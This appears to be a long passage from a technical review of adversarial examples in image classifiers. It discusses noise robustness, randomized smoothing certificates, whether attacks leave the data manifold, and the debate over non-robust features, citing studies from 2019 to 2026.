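The network seems to have learned a threshold. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can round each one to the nearer extreme and erase any change too small to cross the threshold. This is a good defence against an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3, but Gaussian noise has no maximum. With σ = 0.3, it raises about 16% of black pixels by more than 0.3, and a network that rounds these up adds white specks all over the digit. Rounding also makes the output flat for small changes and steep at the threshold, so the half-space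 formula no longer applies. Photographs contain too many intermediate shades for rounding to work well.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on uniform noise had 94.2% accuracy on clean images but 0% under AutoAttack. A network adversarially trained with PGD had 83.8% accuracy on clean images and 46.3% under AutoAttack. It also did better in the noise tests. When each colour value changed by a random amount of up to 0.12, it kept the right answer 94.9% of the time, against 70.5% for the noise-trained network. Zhang's team concludes that robustness to noise comes "for free" with adversarial training but that the reverse is not true.

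That conclusion depends partly on how the benchmark calculates its score. It tests a network only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise, which favours networks with lower accuracy on clean images. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise. By this measure, adversarial training still leads for noise of up to 0.12, by about 80% to 66%, but noise training leads for noise of up to 0.03, by 93% to 84%.

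The half-space formula suggests why good results in weak noise are such poor evidence of robustness to attacks. Noise drawn uniformly between −0.03 and 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017, so it almost never pushes an image across a flat boundary more than 0.07 away. A network can therefore be nearly perfect in such noise even if most images have an error 0.1 away, well within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

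Errors under other corruptions predict adversarial examples less well. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that networks tuned on blurred images improved on new blurred images but hardly changed on noisy ones, and that networks tuned on noisy images hardly changed on blurred ones. Stevinson and colleagues found that as they narrowed a layer of their vision transformers, accuracy on 15 common corruptions fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness stayed low. They take this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability isn't simply a lack of capacity. It is weaker evidence that corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are unrelated, because adversarial robustness was already low and had little room to fall.

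Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, propose a formal link between noise training and adversarial training. They prove a lower bound on accuracy under random perturbations and show that raising it leads to a form of adversarial training in which the examples with the highest loss get less weight. The bound holds because a network that misclassifies an image gives the right class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. The share of noisy copies it misclassifies therefore can't exceed the average loss in noise divided by 0.69. So the method minimises the average loss in noise, as noise training does, but it estimates that average from adversarial examples and uses the weights to correct for their being harder than typical noise.

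### Turning noise accuracy into a guarantee

Ford's team had used the geometry of the half-space to infer nearby errors from mistakes in noise. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used it to show how high accuracy in noise can rule out nearby errors, though only for a modified classifier.

Randomized smoothing starts with any base classifier f. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier g runs f on many noisy copies of x and returns the most common answer. Suppose f gives class A to a share p of the copies, with p above one half. Then g returns A for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

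R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The proof bounds how far the share of A can fall when an attack δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give A to a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses most is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. For this classifier, the share of A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This is the lowest possible share, and it remains above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

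For example, if σ = 0.25 and f gives the right answer on 99% of noisy copies, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. At 90% it falls to 0.32. With μ = 1 − p, the expression for the radius is the same as Ford's formula. For a linear classifier the two results coincide, because smoothing doesn't change its answers. For a neural network, Ford's formula applies to f and the radius to g. An adversarial example for f may lie right beside x, but it has little effect on g, whose answer depends on all the noisy copies.

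No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen's team estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. With 100,000 copies, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy receives the same label.

The base classifier has to be accurate on very noisy images, so the team trained it on images with added Gaussian noise. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier classified 67% of clean photographs correctly, and 49% of photographs were both classified correctly and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of photographs were certified to a radius of 3. More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the information that the network needs.

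The guarantee is much weaker under an ℓ∞ budget. Changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by the same amount produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length 388 times that amount. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore protects against every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.0013, or about a third of one brightness level, while the usual ImageNet budget is four levels.

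## Do adversarial examples lie among natural images or away from them?

The images that a gradient attack produces look like ordinary photographs but, like the noisy images that Ford and colleagues studied, may fall outside the distribution used to measure test error. Natural images occupy a low-dimensional data manifold. An attack can move an image along this manifold, for example by tilting a letter slightly, or off it, by adding a faint pattern that natural images don't contain.

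The location of an error determines how it relates to generalisation. A misclassified image on the manifold of natural images is an ordinary generalisation error that the attacker found by searching, and a large enough test set would contain others like it. Anything that lowers test error should make such errors rarer. An error off the manifold doesn't count towards test error, and the training data contained no information about the right answer there. A network could classify every natural image correctly and still have an off-manifold error near each one.

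### Why training leaves some directions to chance

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed the case of a flat manifold. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training adjusts only that layer's weights. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs. Those inputs lie in the flat subspace, so the changes do too, and the part of the weights at right angles to the subspace keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the output for natural inputs, because its dot product with any of them is zero, but it does affect the output when an attacker moves an input out of the subspace.

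Suppose the input has d dimensions, of which ℓ lie outside the subspace, and that k of the m hidden units are active. Melamed and colleagues proved that the part of the output's gradient pointing out of the subspace almost certainly has a length of at least

√(kℓ/(2md)).

They also found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, leaving 2,856 of the 3,072 dimensions, or 93%. With half the units active, the bound on the gradient's length is then 0.48. If the output for some input were 2 and the gradient stayed constant, a step of length about 4 would bring the output to zero. By comparison, an input with 3,072 entries of size 1 has a length of 55.

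A second theorem proves that a small step out of the subspace flips the network's classification, and that the same step works for many inputs. But the theorem requires far more unused dimensions than hidden units. For inputs the size of a CIFAR image, it covers networks with at most eight hidden units, so it illustrates a mechanism rather than describing a practical classifier. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, shrink the leftover part of the weights and make the network more robust.

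Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) also studied two-layer ReLU networks in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. They proved that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space makes the network more vulnerable off the manifold without affecting generalisation to new natural inputs. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is a linear example of the same separation between test error and robustness.

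### Letters with a known manifold

To find out where real adversarial examples lie, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew. A program makes each image by taking a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts, then shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating it. They also used images of handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), whose manifolds they had to approximate. For each class they trained a VAE-GAN, a generative model that encodes an image as a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and decodes such a code into an image.

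"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" reports attacks on ordinary networks with a version of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, followed by a search for the point on the data manifold nearest to each adversarial example. On FONTS, this point was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. The pattern was the same on EMNIST, where the manifold around each image was approximated by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. The paper's explanation is that if training has made the loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold near an image, moving along the manifold can't raise the loss much, so the gradient must point away from the manifold.

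The right angle is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because a random direction would also leave a 50-dimensional subspace almost at a right angle. Among the 784 pixel values of these images, a random direction has only about a quarter of its length inside such a subspace. The measurements confirm that the usual attacks leave the manifold, but random noise would too.

Stutz and colleagues then confined the attack to the manifold by changing the latent code instead of the pixels. They counted an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label was still the most probable under the true distribution. They tried to ensure this by using a separate decoder for each class. Such examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes also had a recognisable meaning, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

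To test the link with generalisation, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew and test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The relationship was close on FONTS and EMNIST and looser on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GAN's images were less realistic. More data hardly changed the success rate of the usual attacks, whose examples lie off the manifold, except against adversarially trained networks. On CelebA they also measured the average size of the perturbations and reached the same conclusion.

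If on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, training on them should lower test error. It lowered test error substantially on FONTS, especially when there were few training images, but the benefit was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST. Training without the VAE-GAN, on the most damaging shifts, rotations and other simple transformations of each image, restored the benefit. This suggests that the benefit had faded because the VAE-GAN approximated the manifold poorly.

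### Curves that cross themselves

Stutz's team couldn't verify that an attack had left the true label unchanged. Kindermans and Staats designed a task where this can be checked. Each image is a 60 × 60 picture of a curve, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from 1,200 latent numbers and can recalculate the correct answer after any change to them. The program can also produce unlimited data, and the main network trained on 66 million images without seeing any twice.

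This network classified 98.75% of test images correctly. A PGD attack on the pixels, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15 that made the change very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. The researchers then ran PGD on the latent numbers at nine budgets. At the most damaging budget, accuracy was still 94.8%, so confining the attack to the manifold removed more than 90% of the errors. A larger latent budget would not have helped the attacker, because beyond a certain size the changes often altered the true label or made the curve easier to classify.

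Kindermans and Staats also measured how difficult each image was by its distance in latent space to the nearest curve with the opposite label. They found this distance by attacking a separate network until the recalculated label changed, so the true distance may be smaller. Only 6% of ordinary images were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the images the network misclassified without an attack. The remaining on-manifold adversarial errors were nearer the boundary than typical images but further from it than ordinary test errors, and many of them look ambiguous to a person. Errors from the pixel attack were as far from the boundary as typical images, so the attack worked on both easy and difficult curves.

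In a further experiment, they trained the network on images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.08), so that the training distribution included the area around the manifold. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors again lay near the true boundary. The off-manifold explanation and the half-space formula of Ford's team fit this result equally well. According to the formula, noise of this strength pushes an image across a flat decision boundary 0.15 away only 3% of the time, so any network with a lower error rate on noisy images should resist the attack.

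The defence was also harder to maintain on larger images. At 120 × 120 pixels, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 88.52% under an attack with twice the ℓ2 budget, which keeps the change per pixel the same. Kindermans and Staats point out that noise training had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They expect that networks trained on even a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still have adversarial examples.

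### Photographs, where nobody knows the manifold

Experiments on photographs have given conflicting results. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with every step restricted to directions either within a flat approximation of the manifold around the image or at right angles to it. The off-manifold adversarial examples were much closer to the original image than the on-manifold ones, and only slightly further away than those from an unrestricted attack. The on-manifold changes were visually meaningful, and in one case gave an aeroplane some features of a bird.

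Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In one experiment, they restricted an ℓ2 attack to 500 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10's image space. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 12% when the attack used the 500 directions in which images of the class vary most, and to 22% when it used the 500 in which they vary least. The researchers treat attacks along the high-variance directions as on-manifold and infer that these are more effective.

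The two comparisons differ in how much freedom they give the attacker. Xiao and colleagues gave on-manifold and off-manifold attacks 500 directions each. If the manifold has few dimensions, an attacker who can use every direction off it has far more options, which may be why off-manifold attacks did better in the 2021 experiments. Also, 500 is more than twice the number of directions that account for 95% of CIFAR-10's variance, so natural images probably vary very little along many of the "on-manifold" directions.

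Xiao's team also attacked by changing a generative model's latent code, as Stutz and colleagues had done. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained in four ways.

| Training | Unperturbed | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| On pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| On latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| On both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

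Training on either kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other, so standard adversarial training barely reduces a large class of errors. The two attack columns aren't a fair comparison of the attacks' strength, because a small change to the latent code can change the pixels by far more than 8 levels. Training on latent attacks reduced accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images by 13 points but raised accuracy on ImageNet from 74.72% to 78.10%. The effect Stutz's team found on FONTS therefore doesn't carry over reliably to photographs.

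All these studies rely on an approximation of the manifold, and each kind of approximation has its own flaw. A flat space includes too much, since the average of two photographs of frogs lies in every flat space that contains both, but it isn't a natural image. A generative model can produce images that no camera would take and miss others that a camera would. It is also unclear how to define the manifold for photographs. Kindermans and Staats note that lenses and file compression leave faint patterns, so it is hard to say that a given pattern never occurs naturally. They add that classes can overlap, as when a handwritten 1 is indistinguishable from a 7, whereas Stutz and colleagues had treated each class as a separate manifold.

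Some defences moved each image to the nearest point on a learned approximation of the natural image manifold before classifying it, which should remove any off-manifold change. Attackers still defeated them. Kindermans and Staats blame the difficulty of learning the manifold accurately and think the off-manifold explanation is still sound. Until someone learns a better approximation, these failures are also compatible with the view that many adversarial examples made from photographs lie on the manifold.

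### How much of image space does a network call a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9, rather than where a particular attack ends up. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it, they started from images of random noise and followed the gradient of the class's probability until that probability passed 0.9.

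They measured the effective dimension of this set with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, which are at right angles to one another, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is exactly 10 when ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none. If one direction has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1, it is only about 4, because the ratio gives little weight to directions with small variance.

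For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set of images confidently assigned to a class had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The ratio for natural images of a class was about 10. A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network's set and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, with the confidence threshold lowered to 0.8, an ordinary network's sets had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. Samples from the networks' sets look like noise, so nearly all the images that a network confidently classifies as cats do not resemble cats.

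Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial examples exist: if the "cat" set extends in almost every direction, every photograph of a dog must be close to it. They support the argument with a toy model in which the set is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a D-dimensional cube of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

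(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and it falls steadily as d increases. The second is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own directions if the image lies outside it. With D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

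Only the dimension varies in this model, so a higher dimension does cause a shorter distance within it. But the distances are too long to explain adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas a perturbation of 8 levels per colour value has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. The result also depends on R, which the team chose to match the estimated volume of a real network's set.

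The evidence from real networks is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension that lay further from both random starting images and natural images. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was still about 250. There was a similar correlation on ImageNet. A few classes in the most robust networks had ratios between about 80 and 310, and some of their samples were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

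Neither correlation shows that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. No one had trained these networks to reduce it, and adversarial training may change both quantities by making the network less sensitive to its input. The sampling method may also build in part of the relationship. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so if a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the samples keep nearly all of the noise's variety. A short distance then automatically produces a high measured dimension. The fixed threshold of 0.9 also selects a more extreme set for robust networks than for ordinary ones, because robust networks typically give the right class a probability of only 60% to 70% on test images. A direct test would lower the dimension by some other means and then measure robust accuracy.

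### Do robust networks categorise images as people do?

Sets with fewer dimensions need not match human categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this directly with four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained at a budget of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images that the two would confidently place in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They searched the inputs of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, so that the images would contain object-like forms. The search used only the classifiers' outputs, so a hidden gradient couldn't mislead it.

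This produced 1,008 images from eight classes. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes that the classifiers had given, and every image received ten judgements. On the images made to have it disagree with another network, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other nine participants who judged an image matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten participants agreed, the classifiers matched their choice no more often than chance.

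The design partly explains this. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one agreed with each person, and the average across the four had to be about 50%. One classifier could still have matched people well while the others did badly, but none did. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a network with human-like categories would have scored at least 85%.

A comparison with 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, avoids this problem. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with participants more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

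The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training had brought these classifiers closer to human judgement. Reznik's team cites earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with a robust network when its answer differed from an ordinary network's. The images in the study come from a generator's approximation of the manifold and are often far from any training image, so they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense of slightly altered photographs. Adversarial training at this budget controls a network's answers only within four brightness levels of each training photograph.

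## Do networks rely on predictive patterns that people cannot see?

A network can label a photograph as people do and still use different evidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial examples exist partly because networks use patterns that people do not notice but that help the networks generalise. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label. Training does not favour a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. If a small perturbation can make that texture indicate a different label, an attacker can change the network's answer without changing anything a person would notice.

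### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For a positive number ρ, the feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data distribution. For a positive number γ, it is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

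E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average under attack is below zero. It helps a network classify natural images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

Suppose an image consists of two measurements with independent, normally distributed noise. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, the first has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.89. An attacker who can move a measurement by 0.2 lowers these values to 0.57 and −0.89. The second measurement is therefore more useful before the attack, but it is a non-robust feature.

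The most accurate classifier for this problem gives the second measurement 40 times the weight of the first. It is right 98.7% of the time, but only 9% of the time under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.2. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84% of the time, and 79% under the same attack. The attacker here exploits the second measurement, which is the more predictive of the two, whereas the direction exploited in Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary was of no use for classifying natural images.

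Ilyas's team analysed this kind of problem for any number of measurements. They proved that, for a given total variance, an attack harms the standard classifier least when the data vary equally in every direction. Directions with little variance give an ℓ2 attacker an advantage, and robust training makes the classifier less sensitive to those directions.

### A training set without non-robust features

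If non-robust features in the data cause vulnerability, ordinary training on data without them should produce a more robust network. No one can edit such features out of a photograph by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They used the numbers in its penultimate layer, from which the network calculates its class scores.

For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until the robust network's penultimate layer gave nearly the same numbers as it did for x. They then gave the altered image the label of x. The random image's content has no connection with that label, so only the features that the robust network uses should predict it. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way, using an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

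The table shows accuracy on the original test set, with ℓ2 budgets for the attacks.

| Training images | Training method | Unperturbed | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Filtered by robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Filtered by ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

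Ordinary training on the first filtered dataset, without any adversarial examples, gave a network some robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method or the network's design. The control makes it unlikely that the filtering procedure itself produced the robustness.

Later tests found much less robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and tested the result at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training gave 61.6% robust accuracy, but ordinary training on the filtered images gave only 2.0%. They conclude that the filtered images still contain non-robust features. The experiment supports the view that the data play a role, but it hasn't produced a dataset on which ordinary training can replace adversarial training.

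### A training set that looks mislabelled

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify natural images:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list.
3. Use PGD to perturb the image until the network classifies it as t. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used 100 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
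4. Label the perturbed image t.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unperturbed images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. Under the fixed rule, every cat has the label "deer" and every dog has the label "frog". Someone who learned the classes from these pictures would call every new cat a deer and score about zero.

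The new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images after training with the fixed rule, and to 63.3% after training with random targets. Random guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, the accuracies were 64.4% and 87.9%. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 44% and 55% on a test set that other researchers collected later, so the result doesn't depend on one much-used test set.

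Under the fixed rule, a network that learns from the visible objects rather than the perturbations will mislabel the test images. It would learn to call cats "deer", for example. But the trained network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of test images. When Ilyas's team made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the result reversed. A network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%.

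These results are hard to explain if adversarial perturbations exploit only the quirks of one network. A second network trained on the perturbed images would learn those quirks, but learning them would not help it classify unperturbed photographs. The perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in natural images and predict their labels.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that an attacker could use the same result to corrupt training data. Once the classes are renamed, every training image in the experiment has its correct label and an almost invisible perturbation. A network trained on those images would give 43.7% of new images a shifted label, such as "bird" for a cat.

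### A different account of transfer

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because of features in the data, not because the networks learn similar linear weights, as Goodfellow's team had proposed. Two networks trained on the same task are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features fools both, whether or not the networks are close to linear.

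To test this, the team took the fixed-rule images they had made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and trained networks of five designs on them. They also trained each design on normal images and attacked it with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from the relabelled images were easier to fool with these adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if both results depend on how many features a design shares with the ResNet-50.

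### Did the visible object leak into the perturbation?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper, with replies from Ilyas's team. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), concerned the version with random targets. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning new labels at random removes the link between feature and label, but PGD then pushes each image slightly towards its new label. This might move the feature by 0.1 towards the new label's value every time. A network can learn from a small but consistent shift, and will then do well on natural images, where the feature is at full strength. Some of the 63.3% could therefore come from features that people can see.

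A control in the original paper suggests that such leakage occurs. When the targets were random and an adversarially trained network made the perturbations, the new network still scored 25.2%, although those perturbations should contain few strong non-robust features.

In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that leakage can occur with random targets and said they had designed the fixed rule partly to prevent it. Under that rule, the cat feature is strongly associated with the wrong label and a shift of 0.1 can't reverse the association, so this kind of leakage cannot account for the 43.7%.

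Nakkiran's replication shows that whether the network relies more on the perturbation or the object depends on the attack. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ten steps of PGD, the new network gave 23.7% of test images the correct label and 40.4% the shifted label, so it relied more on the visible object. Still, 23.7% is far more than the object alone could explain.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection, that a network can learn from another network's wrong answers on unperturbed images. Engstrom and colleagues replied that these wrong answers also pass on features. If a moderately accurate network labels a horse on grass as "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a second network can learn the same association, which is useful because many frog photographs are green. In their own experiment, the fixed rule chose the labels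 regardless of the first network's natural mistakes, so only the perturbations could connect the images with useful evidence for those labels.

### Is the definition too broad?

Goh's second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), showed that combining a robust feature with a useless one can produce a feature that is non-robust under the formal definition. An example is the score a + 10b, where a is robust and b is almost zero in natural images. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart of this kind, which agrees with it on natural data.

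Ilyas's team accepts that the definition allows such combinations, but argues that they can't explain the second experiment. If the attack had changed only b, a network trained on the relabelled images would have failed the normal test, because it would have learned either to rely on b, which is useless on natural images, or to connect a with the wrong label. The experiment therefore supports the claim that PGD alters patterns that are themselves predictive, which is a narrower condition than the definition sets.

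### Perturbations with nothing useful in them

Nakkiran also showed that not every adversarial example contains useful features. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network while keeping ten others, trained from different random starts, on the correct answer. At each step his method lowered the sum of two losses:

- the target network's loss measured against the wrong class
- the average loss of the ten other networks measured against the correct class

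The method fooled its target about as often as ordinary PGD did, but the examples almost never transferred to a newly trained network that the attack had not used. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The table gives his results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Measurement | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
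| Transfers to a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Correct labels after training on relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Shifted labels after training on relabelled images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned from the visible objects, so it labelled cats as "deer". It learned almost nothing about natural images from the perturbations. This is a counterexample to the view that all adversarial perturbations consist of useful features.

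Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, contains no non-robust features on any reasonable definition. Every image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), apart from pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell black from white under any perturbation of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so overfitting to the wrong labels had caused the vulnerability.

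Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and the original paper includes a footnote to that effect. They had claimed that correcting such defects will not remove the vulnerability as long as networks also rely on useful, non-robust features. They added that Nakkiran's results strengthen the connection between features and transfer, because the examples that carried no useful features were the ones that failed to transfer.

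*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, concluded that even initially sceptical commentators had failed to refute the argument and had mostly extended the findings. This conclusion is fair for the claim that useful, non-robust features exist, but Nakkiran's counterexamples limit how much those features can explain.

### Do the patterns help with other kinds of training?

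A pattern can predict a label but carry little information about the object. If someone stamped a small mark on every training photograph of a cat, a network could learn to recognise cats by the mark. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help under several methods of training, not only when a network learns from labels.

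They built datasets of robust and non-robust features by matching penultimate layers, as Ilyas's team did in its first experiment. They then trained networks on these datasets with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with the accuracy the same method achieved on the original images.

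On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, non-robust features gave 64.5% of the original accuracy when the network learned from labels, but 14.1% with a diffusion model. Robust features gave 88.0% and 86.1% respectively. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features gave 30.7% of the original accuracy under the worst of the four methods, compared with 79.1% for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

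Their datasets may exaggerate the difference. Each "non-robust" image still looks mostly like the random photograph it started from, which is unrelated to its new label. A method trained without labels is unlikely to keep a faint pattern when a much more prominent object fills the image. The results show that non-robust features are less widely useful than robust ones, but they don't contradict Ilyas's team, whose definition requires only that a feature predict the label.

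Li's team also found that adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. This fits the feature-based account of transfer if networks trained by different methods learn different non-robust features.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The relabelling result also holds for medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five datasets with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on the relabelled images scored well above chance on all five. Average per-class accuracy was 59.2% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The team used only random targets, so leaked robust features may have contributed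 to these scores.

Mouton's team also tested networks on images altered by noise, blur, compression and other corruptions. On retinal scans, these corruptions reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 82.9% to 27.7%, while an adversarially trained network had 60.9% accuracy on the corrupted scans. The researchers attribute the ordinary network's drop to its reliance on non-robust features. But adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, so the comparison can't isolate that cause.

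*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests another explanation for the relabelling experiment. Each perturbation may combine many genuine features that interfere with the target's features, and a new network could learn from this mixture. The useful information would then come from an unfamiliar combination of ordinary features, rather than a separate set of patterns that people can't see. The paper's experiments connect superposition with robustness but don't test this explanation.

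Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples rely on predictive features. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts, and measured how much the attack changed the copies' average output on each image. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between natural images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a weakness of the attacked network alone, which the team calls an adversarial bug.

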